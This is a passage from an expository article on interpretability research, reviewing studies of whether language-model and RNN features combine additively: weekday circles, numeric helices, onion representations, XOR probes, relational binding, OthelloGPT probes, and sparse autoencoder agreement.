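Gupta and colleagues also tested directly whether weekdays add to other features. They took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. These form a table with a row for each context and a column for each day, a larger version of the king–queen square. In the plane of the circle, the activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. The researchers then subtracted from each activation the average of the seven versions of its excerpt. If context and weekday added exactly, all Mondays would then coincide. Instead, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, which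 reduced the squared scatter to about an eighth of its original value. So most of the effect of context is a shift that all seven days share, and the rest is interaction. Some of the interaction probably arises because contexts also enlarge or shrink the circle. The curved feature is therefore close to additive within this plane, though the figures don't cover any other dimensions.

### Numbers on a helix

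Numbers need more than one circle. The number 17 is close to 18 in size, but it shares its last digit with 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine vectors. One has the weight a itself, and the others have the weights

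cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. The circle with period T = 10 represents a number's last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is odd.

They tested the helix by patching, which means replacing an activation during a run. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with patching in the whole original activation or only its first nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The table shows the largest rise at any layer.

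| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix restores most of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. On three of the tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations also contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

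The helix by itself is another curved feature that can add to others. The interaction appears when the model works out the answer. At the last token of the problem, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation as

helix(a) + helix(b) + helix(a + b)

The terms helix(a) and helix(b) add without interacting, but helix(a + b) cannot be split into a part for a and a part for b. The reason is the formula for the cosine of a sum:

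cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The right-hand side multiplies functions of a by functions of b. With T = 2, for example, the cosine is 1 if a + b is even and −1 if it is odd. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the four values are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the second difference is 4. The sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, which is an exclusive or.

The position of a + b on a circle is not the sum of the positions of a and b, so GPT-J needs a nonlinear step to compute it. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. The feedforward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b describes the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do. GPT-J demonstrably uses this interaction, although the evidence covers only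 addition with small numbers in three mid-sized models.

### Positions coded by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat, in order, up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. Each network had to store the whole sequence in one vector before repeating it. Networks with a vector of 48 numbers reproduced 95% of the sequences exactly, and those with 128 or more reproduced practically all of them.

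One would expect the network to use different directions for different positions, so that "c in first place" and "c in second place" have separate vectors. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, however, which is a lot for a vector with 48 or 64 entries. The smallest networks use the same direction for a token in every position and mark the position by the length of the vector. Suppose the lengths are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequences c, a, b and a, c, b then become

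c + 0.1a + 0.01b and a + 0.1c + 0.01b

The network can output the token with the largest vector, subtract that vector, output the token that is now largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next. (In the trained networks, each entry of the vector has its own set of scales, so the directions are only roughly constant.)

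To test this, they tried to change one stored token without disturbing the others. For the onion test, they added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. For the linear tests, they searched for a separate subspace for each position or each pair of neighbouring tokens, and replaced its contents. The table shows how often the network then output the intended sequence.

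| Size of the network's vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for onions comes from the two smallest network sizes, where only the onion test succeeds. The test also succeeds in large networks that have a separate subspace for every position, so passing it is not enough to show that a network uses an onion.

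The onion representation is usually cited as a failure of the linear representation hypothesis, but the contributions of its positions still seem to roughly add. In the onion test, the added vector depends only on the position and on the old and new tokens, not on the rest of the sequence, and the edit mostly works. However, scaling doesn't represent intensity, because making the vector for c ten times as long moves c to an earlier position instead of storing "more c". Linear reading also fails, as it did for x = a₁ + 2a₂ in the first section. For networks of size 64, neither linear probes nor small neural networks could recover the sequence in a single step, but probes that removed one token at a time could.

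Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that an onion representation only suits information that a network needs in a fixed order. They suspect that something similar could develop in large language models, which must also fit many features into limited space. The evidence so far comes only from the smallest networks on one artificial task.

### Exclusive or

When two features add, no linear probe can read their exclusive or. A probe answers "yes" if its score S is above zero. As in the first section's example, a linear score has a second difference of zero when the features add, so

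S(neither) + S(both) = S(first only) + S(second only)

To detect the exclusive or, a probe would have to make both scores on the left negative and both on the right positive, which is impossible. The activations for the four combinations are the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight cut separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. A probe can get at most three corners right, for example by answering "yes" whenever at least one feature is present. If the four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is then 75%. Noise doesn't raise this limit if it is the same for all four combinations.

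An accuracy clearly above 75% is therefore evidence of an interaction, but the interaction may be tiny, because a probe can detect one of any size unless noise hides it. For example, if the activation is (a₁, a₂, 0.01a₁a₂), a probe with weights (1, 1, −200) computes a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, which is exactly the exclusive or of a₁ and a₂.

In 2023 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models that represent two features linearly also tend to represent their exclusive or (whether exactly one of the two is present), even if they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024) set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but ended up agreeing with Shah after training probes on activations of LLaMA-2-13B. In one dataset, each text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A model has no obvious use for the exclusive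 or of "true" and "banana".

Readers who tried to reproduce the finding had mixed results. One used an internal model and product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the tone of the review were over 90% accurate, but the probe for the exclusive or of the two reached at most 75%, no better than additive features would allow. Others tested Pythia-70M, a very small model, and their exclusive-or probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. The claim that the finding holds for "arbitrary" features may therefore be too strong.

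Several explanations came up in the discussion of Marks's post:

- *Interference.* The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. If the first feature's vector is v₁ without the second feature and v₁ + δ with it, the second difference is δ. A probe can use δ even if it has no function.
- *Usefulness.* Some of the combinations do help. "Not" reverses whether a statement is true, so the exclusive or of "contains not" and another feature may be just what the model needs. This cannot explain "true" and "banana".
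- *Computing in advance.* Early layers may compute many combinations because the model cannot yet know which of them later layers will need. One commenter suggested that the unused combinations should then disappear if training rewarded sparse activations.

Marks wanted to know whether interference or usefulness explains the surprising number of combinations, and Shah expected a mixture of both. The experiments do not settle this. They also do not establish that the model uses the combinations, because they used only probes, which Kutluozen and colleagues showed can succeed even on an untrained network.

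Marks was mainly worried about what this means for probes. If someone trains a probe for true statements using only statements about geography, "true" and the exclusive or of "true" and "about geography" are always opposites in the training data, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two and fail on other subjects. If models represent arbitrary combinations of features, there are far too many such confusions to rule out by collecting more varied data. Shah replied that the model's basic features probably vary much more strongly in the activations than their combinations do, so a probe will mostly find the basic ones. Marks agreed that this is likely but not guaranteed.

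### Who is on top of whom?

Relations are also hard to represent as sums, but for a different reason. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck and a capybara. If the activation is just the duck vector plus the capybara vector, it is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck, because the order of addition does not matter. To distinguish the two scenes, the network must bind each animal to its role. The paper surveys proposed methods for doing this, many of them decades old.

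The simplest is matrix binding. It uses two fixed matrices, A for the animal on top and B for the one underneath:

r = Ax + By

Let the duck be (1, 0) and the capybara (0, 1). Let A copy an animal's two numbers into the first two entries of r, and let B copy them into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). The roles can also share entries. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, Ax and By are nearly orthogonal, so the network can read either with little interference. The drawback is that every animal now has two vectors, one for each role, and a sparse autoencoder may turn these into duplicate latents.

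Whether matrix binding is additive depends on what one counts as a feature. "Duck on top" always contributes the same vector, whatever is underneath, so features of this kind add exactly. But if the features are the animal and its role, they interact. With d for the duck and c for the capybara, the second difference is

Ad − Ac − Bd + Bc = (A − B)(d − c)

and this is zero only if the roles make no difference. The onion representation is also a form of matrix binding. Its matrices do little more than change the length of a vector, which is why its roles are so hard to tell apart.

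Transformers seem well suited to matrix binding. An attention head multiplies information from other tokens by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current token's activation. A head that always attends to the previous token would turn the activation tᵢ into tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, where the matrix A marks the added part as coming from that token. Wattenberg and Viégas call the resemblance to matrix binding suggestive but inexact. The matrices of real attention heads pass on only part of the information, and different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly orthogonal directions.

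Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, bind two vectors x and y by multiplying every entry of x by every entry of y, which gives the table xyᵀ. Let x represent the animal on top and y the one below. If the duck's vector is nonzero only in its first entry and the capybara's only in its second, the table for a duck on a capybara has its only nonzero entry in row 1, column 2. For a capybara on a duck, that entry is in row 2, column 1. Multiplying the table by y recovers x up to a scale factor, since xyᵀy = ‖y‖²x.

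The tensor product xyᵀ is a true interaction. If the top animal changes from x to x′ and the bottom one from y to y′, the second difference is (x′ − x)(y′ − y)ᵀ, which is never zero when both animals change. Each pair of animals has its own vector, so m animals need m² vectors, compared with 2m for matrix binding. The product also has n² entries, while the activation has only n, so a network would have to compress it. There is little evidence that networks use tensor products. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

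A language model doesn't have to store the whole relation in one activation, because it has one for every token. In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models link tokens by giving them matching labels. In "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome", the activations for "Anna" and "Oslo" would share one label, and those for "Ben" and "Rome" another. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, a fixed matrix M extracts the label, and two tokens t₁ and t₂ belong together if

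Mt₁ ≈ Mt₂

Each activation could still be a sum of a word's meaning and its label. The relation between Anna and Oslo appears only when the model compares two activations, and a comparison by inner product multiplies their entries together. Adding each token's features on their own would therefore not capture the relation.

Other relations may lie between tokens. In BERT, an older language model, Hewitt and Manning found a linear map after which the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Prakash and colleagues described a mechanism that seems to work like a pointer, attaching to one token the position of another that holds the relevant information.

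Wattenberg and Viégas present their survey as a call for experiments and do not claim to know how widely models use any of these methods. Binding labels would be especially hard to find by looking for features. A label only has to differ from the other labels in the same text, so the one that links Anna to Oslo may have no meaning of its own and could link two other words in the next text.

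## What changes when nobody has defined the features beforehand?

In the king–queen example, a person chose gender and royalty as the features and decided which word belongs in each cell of the table, so anyone can compute the second difference. Researchers who study a language model have only its activations and hope to find the features in them. They can't test for additivity until they choose some features, and their choice affects the result because the same activations can be additive for one pair of features and show an interaction for another.

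### One board, two vocabularies

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without ever showing it a board. They then tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks could do it, with one network per square according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). OthelloGPT therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

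*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network and changed only the labels. Its linear probes classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" instead of black or white. The table shows their accuracy in percent at four of the eight layers.

| Probe | First | Second | Fourth | Seventh |
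|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The linear colour probes' 75% accuracy overstates how well they work, and they may have learned almost nothing about colour. Over a full game of 60 moves, about 46% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

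This fits the explanation in the first section, that colour is the exclusive or of ownership and side to move. To see what it means for additivity, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when its colour matches the player's, so m = c × t is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
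|---|---|---|
| Black disc (c = 1) | m = 1 | m = −1 |
| White disc (c = −1) | m = −1 | m = 1 |

Suppose the network stores ownership along a direction v and the side to move along a direction w, so that x = b + mv + tw. With ownership and side to move as the features, this is the additive model, and the second difference is zero. With colour and side to move as the features, ownership is their product, m = ct, and so is a pure interaction. The same activations are then x = b + ctv + tw, and the second difference is 4v. Colour has no direction of its own, because the average activation is b for both black and white discs when each side is to move equally often.

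Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the direction. In 1,000 test positions, they added the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations to flip one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which relied on their nonlinear probes, averaged 0.12 errors.

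In hindsight, this coding suits the rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that stores ownership can therefore apply one rule on every turn. But people picture the board in black and white, so the first researchers labelled it that way. Nanda and colleagues give another example, in which a network that computes gravity has a unit whose value equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

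The king–queen square allows the same change of vocabulary. Let g be +1 for female and −1 for male, let r be +1 for royal and −1 for common, and let p = g × r. Then p is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". Any four vectors can be written as

x = b + g·v₁ + r·v₂ + p·v₃

This is the decomposition by Trager and colleagues from the first section, and v₃ is the interaction. But r is also equal to g × p. Someone who started with gender and p as the two features would call v₂ the interaction, and would find a large interaction even if the four word vectors were perfectly additive in gender and r. Nobody chooses p as a feature for words, because people have no use for the property of being either a man or a queen. In an unfamiliar network, it is harder to know which of the three properties to treat as the product of the other two.

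### A large enough dictionary fits anything

If all three properties count as features, the claim that the four vectors are additive would be true of any four vectors, because the constant b and three directions are enough to fit four points exactly.

The same happens on a larger scale. In the first section's example of ten two-valued features, 11 vectors are enough if the features add. But a dictionary with one vector for each of the 1,024 combinations fits whether they add or not, and each activation is then formally a "sum" of one term. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every input in the data. Lewis Smith, the interpretability researcher who distinguished the strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis, credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with observing that a sparse autoencoder of unlimited size is uninteresting for this reason.

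Keeping the dictionary small is not enough either. Any activation with d entries is a sum of d unit vectors, one along each coordinate axis, each multiplied by the matching entry. These vectors form a small dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly, but nearly all of them are used on every input, and we learn nothing about the network from them.

One can always have a small dictionary or few active vectors per input, but the data may not allow both at once. A claim that activations are additive in features yet to be found therefore needs to include the size of the dictionary, the number of vectors active at once, and the size of the remaining error. A small dictionary also lets us predict activations for combinations of features we haven't measured. If ten features add, measuring the activation with none of them and with each one alone determines the activations for the other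 1,013 combinations, whereas a dictionary with one entry per combination gives no prediction for a new combination.

Sparse autoencoders limit both numbers, but the sparsity limit can favour compound latents over additive ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger sparse autoencoder can use nine latents, one for every coloured shape, with one active at a time. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, have length 1 and are both active at strength 1. The two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" latent, whose vector also has length 1, needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild the same activation. The penalty on total strength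 is therefore lower for the compound latent, even though colour and shape add exactly.

### Do sparse autoencoders agree with one another?

If activations had one correct set of features, and sparse autoencoders found it, different sparse autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same set. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, meaning they cannot be split further. They tested completeness and atomicity using eight sparse autoencoders, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

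Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one. If a latent made the rebuilt activations more accurate, it carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it made them less accurate, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and was now counting it twice. Cosine similarity between the two autoencoders' dictionary vectors predicted the outcome fairly well, with 0.7 as the dividing line. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

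The error fell a little with each doubling of the number of latents, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, while the number active at once stayed between 35 and 44. It did not level off at any size that might be the right one.

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" learned to reconstruct each of the 49,152 vectors from about four of the 2,304 vectors in its own dictionary. It split the vector of a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of about the same size.

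The pieces accounted for 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors. The other 45% may be the meta-SAE's error, or it may include something specific to Einstein that no sum of general properties can capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that a latent with a clear meaning need not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

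Even at a fixed size, the result depends on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers. They paired the latents of two sparse autoencoders one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if the weights that detect it and its dictionary vector both led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 42% of the roughly 32,000 latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of the roughly 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

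Training more sparse autoencoders reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire, but the latent matched to it in another sparse autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Anyone who trained only that second sparse autoencoder would have missed the country-name feature.

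The disagreement depends partly on the method. Shared latents became rarer with larger dictionaries and more common with longer training. Sparse autoencoders trained with the penalty on total strength agreed more than the newer TopK type, which keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty, had found over 90% agreement. Some of the disagreement may be due to imperfect training, since the objective has many local optima. That part would occur even if the network had one true set of features.

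Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared individual latents across 96 sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most latents had a match in almost all of them, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and few were in between. The criterion for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only dictionary vectors.

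The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them also reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

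They also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space, although the individual vectors differ. Axes pointing north and east can describe any point in a plane, and so can axes turned by 45 degrees. If the data favour neither choice, different training runs may settle on different axes. For such features, the question of which directions are the real ones has no answer, though the plane itself is real. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the shared region has an effective size of 59–65% of the full number of dimensions by their measure, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

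### Is there a complete list to find?

These experiments are based on the idea that a network has a definite list of features and that a large enough dictionary would contain them all. Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued against this idea in 2024. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but he disputed the combination of two stronger assumptions: that *everything* a network represents is a direction, and that each direction has one simple meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the network, and people could check that description for anything dangerous.

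He first doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. Even "dog" may not be simple, because "greyhound" could be another feature, a variation of "dog" or one of its parts. The example of colours and shapes also comes from his essay, where he uses it to warn that a longer catalogue may list combinations instead of their parts.

Second, a direction may play a role in the computation without representing anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a network had one, researchers who looked only at the texts that activate it might find no pattern, even though its role in the computation would be easy to understand.

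His third argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it knew something without storing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it, and perhaps nothing in the program separately represents that reason. Explicit representation also has to end somewhere. If a network recognises Arabic using an "Arabic" feature, we still have to explain how the feature detects Arabic, and eventually the explanation must be a mechanism that contains no further features.

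This last argument seems right, but it only limits what a list of features can explain. A network could compute each feature by a process that no such list describes and still store everything in its activations additively. The doubt about simple concepts matters more for additivity, because without a preferred set of features there is no single answer to whether the features add.

One reader objected that existing methods cannot distinguish a network for which the strong hypothesis is false from one for which it is true but whose features no human could interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the model of one direction per feature would be evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the weekday circles as an example. He added that if a true set of features existed, a sparse autoencoder of the right size and settings ought to converge on it, but he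 knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

Smith later thought he had been too cautious and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He thought the regress in the "Arabic" example refuted any version in which every direction has a simple meaning. He found a version with no claim about meaning more defensible, though he remained sceptical of it. In his view, the field had largely moved toward the same position and now uses sparse autoencoders to explore a network rather than to find its true variables.

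Lee and colleagues respond to the same vagueness with their proposal that each claim name its feature, model, location and data. Their formal definition adds a rule that gives the correct value y of the feature for every input, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b give

average error of (Wx + b) as a prediction of y ≤ ε

A separate condition tests whether the model uses the representation. In OthelloGPT, if up to 2% of answers can be wrong, the feature "mine, yours, empty" meets the first condition from the fourth layer onward, while "black, white, empty" does not meet it at any layer. The two results no longer conflict because they are about different features.

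The definition makes claims testable, but the test is only whether a probe can read a feature, and readable features need not add, as the first section showed. Researchers must also know the features before starting, like the person with the king–queen table. Using a latent from a sparse autoencoder as the feature would make the test too easy. In a basic sparse autoencoder, a latent is active exactly when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so a linear probe can always read whether it is active, and passing the test would not show that the network has any such feature.

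### A theory in which the features are unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also calculated how many features a network can store, argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that the search for one true set of features is more promising than these results suggest. They start from a strict form of the additive model, in which every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions from a set of M, with at most K active on any input and no negative strengths. The directions must also be far enough apart that two different sums of K features never give nearly the same activation.

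Their first theorem shows that this dictionary is the only efficient one. Suppose another dictionary of the same general kind also rebuilds every activation exactly, with at most k vectors active at once. The two dictionaries must be identical, except for the order of their entries, if k is less than K, if they are the same size and k = K, or if the other dictionary is smaller and k is less than 2K. A smaller dictionary is therefore possible only if some inputs need at least 2K vectors. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked them in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

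They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk. The person then needs a second invented word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree" instead of "tree".

The theorem is compatible with the earlier argument that a dictionary with one entry per combination fits anything, because its richness condition excludes such dictionaries. Richness requires that, for every set of K features, the inputs produce so many different mixtures of strengths that no finite collection of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. If "blue" and "square" can each have any strength, their sums fill part of a plane, and no finite number of compound latents used one at a time can cover it.

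Richness is a demanding condition, and it fails in the examples that have come up most often here:

- *Features that are only on or off.* Suppose there are ten of them and at most two are on at once. Ten vectors describe every combination with two active. But 55 vectors, one for each feature and one for each of the 45 pairs, do it with one active. Since the strengths never vary, the larger dictionary is exact too, and the solution is not unique. Gender and royalty in the king–queen square are features of this kind.
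- *Interactions that count as features.* If "female and royal" has a direction of its own, which is on exactly when the other two features are, then no input has "female" and "royal" without it. The theorem requires inputs with every combination, so it doesn't apply.
- *Nested categories.* No dog is not an animal, so "dog" never occurs without "animal". Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for one form of this case. It identifies when each feature is on, but leaves its direction partly undetermined.

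Strictly speaking, richness also requires infinitely many inputs, so it is an idealisation for any network that reads texts of limited length.

A real sparse autoencoder is much smaller than M and makes errors, so the theory's practical part is a second theorem, the recovery principle. It says that a dictionary with m entries will contain a close match for feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more of the common features and keep the ones that smaller dictionaries found. The theorem assumes that the sparse autoencoder is close to optimal and has the right value of K, and that no feature always occurs with another. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features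 covered grows only with the square root of m. For m = 4,096, that is 64 times an unknown constant.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones, so this result is compatible with that of Leask and colleagues, who measured how many latents of a larger dictionary already exist in a smaller one.

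In another test, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. The shared fraction of principal components had a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. As dictionaries grow, narrower latents replace some broad features, but these broad features were also predicted to return in the largest dictionaries. Both broad and narrow features were indeed recovered best at the two largest sizes.

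The overlap of 26–59% is close to the 30–42% that Paulo and Belrose reported for different random seeds, although the models and matching rules differ. One paper takes such numbers as evidence against a universal set of features and the other as evidence for atomic ones. The numbers are low compared with complete agreement but very high compared with chance, since two random vectors with thousands of entries almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Because the constant C is unknown, the theory does not predict the amount of overlap, so almost any figure well above chance would have been consistent with it. It does predict that the shared latents should be the common ones. This held in the embedding models, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2.

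A latent could also persist without being atomic. If two features nearly always occur together in the training texts, a compound of the two may appear in every dictionary. Also, an embedding model produces a single vector per text, whereas a language model computes activations for each token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

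## What does an additive decomposition do to features that interact?

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs every activation as a sum of dictionary vectors, even if the network did not combine its features by addition. When two features interact, the sparse autoencoder must either omit the interaction or represent it in the dictionary. Small numerical examples show which option gives the lower training loss, and that features that add perfectly can lead to much the same dictionary.

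### Three ways to rebuild "Starbucks"

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the problem with the word "Starbucks". A text can mention a star and a cup of coffee without having anything to do with the company. Suppose that a network has these activations (the numbers are invented):

- neither = (0, 0, 0)
- star = (1, 0, 0)
- coffee = (0, 1, 0)
- Starbucks = (1, 1, 2)

The second difference is (1, 1, 2) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2). The third entry is the interaction, which represents whatever is specific to the company. The table compares three ways of rebuilding the Starbucks activation. Its last column gives the training objective from the first section, which is the squared error plus λ times the sum of strengths, with λ = 1.

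| Latents in use | Number active | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Cost at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star and coffee | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Star, coffee and remainder | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One compound latent | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The star and coffee latents together give (1, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 2² = 4. Adding a third latent with the vector (0, 0, 1) removes the error but requires a strength of 2. A compound latent with the vector (1, 1, 2)/√6 reconstructs the activation by itself, at a strength of √6 ≈ 2.45.

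Koromilas and colleagues argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only two options. It can have a dedicated latent for Starbucks, which hides the parts, or it can use the star and coffee latents, which cannot distinguish the company from a chance mention of both. The remainder latent is a third option, and it would be the most informative one, because it separates the interaction from the two features. But it costs more than the compound latent, both in total strength and in the number of latents active at once. (Their remedy is to let the decoder multiply latents as well as add them.)

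### A compound latent is no proof of interaction

Without the interaction, Starbucks is at (1, 1, 0), and the strengths are the same as for the blue square in the previous section. The separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a compound latent with the vector (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a strength of 1.41. The compound latent again has the lower penalty, even though there is no interaction to capture.

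To benefit from this, the sparse autoencoder must switch off the two separate latents whenever the compound one is on, which is easy with a ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ are the first two entries of the activation, the star latent can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the coffee latent ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the compound latent √2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The star latent is then active for a star alone but not for a star with coffee.

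A compound latent also takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could have had. Suppose one place is left, λ is 0.1, and the alternative is a rare feature of strength 1. Ignoring small adjustments to the strengths, the rare feature adds an error of 1 to the loss each time it occurs without its own latent. With one, it adds only 0.1, so the latent reduces the loss by 0.9. For a pair that simply adds, a compound latent reduces the loss by only 0.1 × (2 − 1.41) ≈ 0.06 per occurrence, so the pair must be roughly 15 times as common as the rare feature to get the place. If the pair interacts as in the table, the compound latent reduces the loss by almost 4, and the pair gets the place even if it is only a quarter as common as the rare feature. On these numbers, a compound latent for a rare pair would be better evidence of interaction than one for a very common pair.

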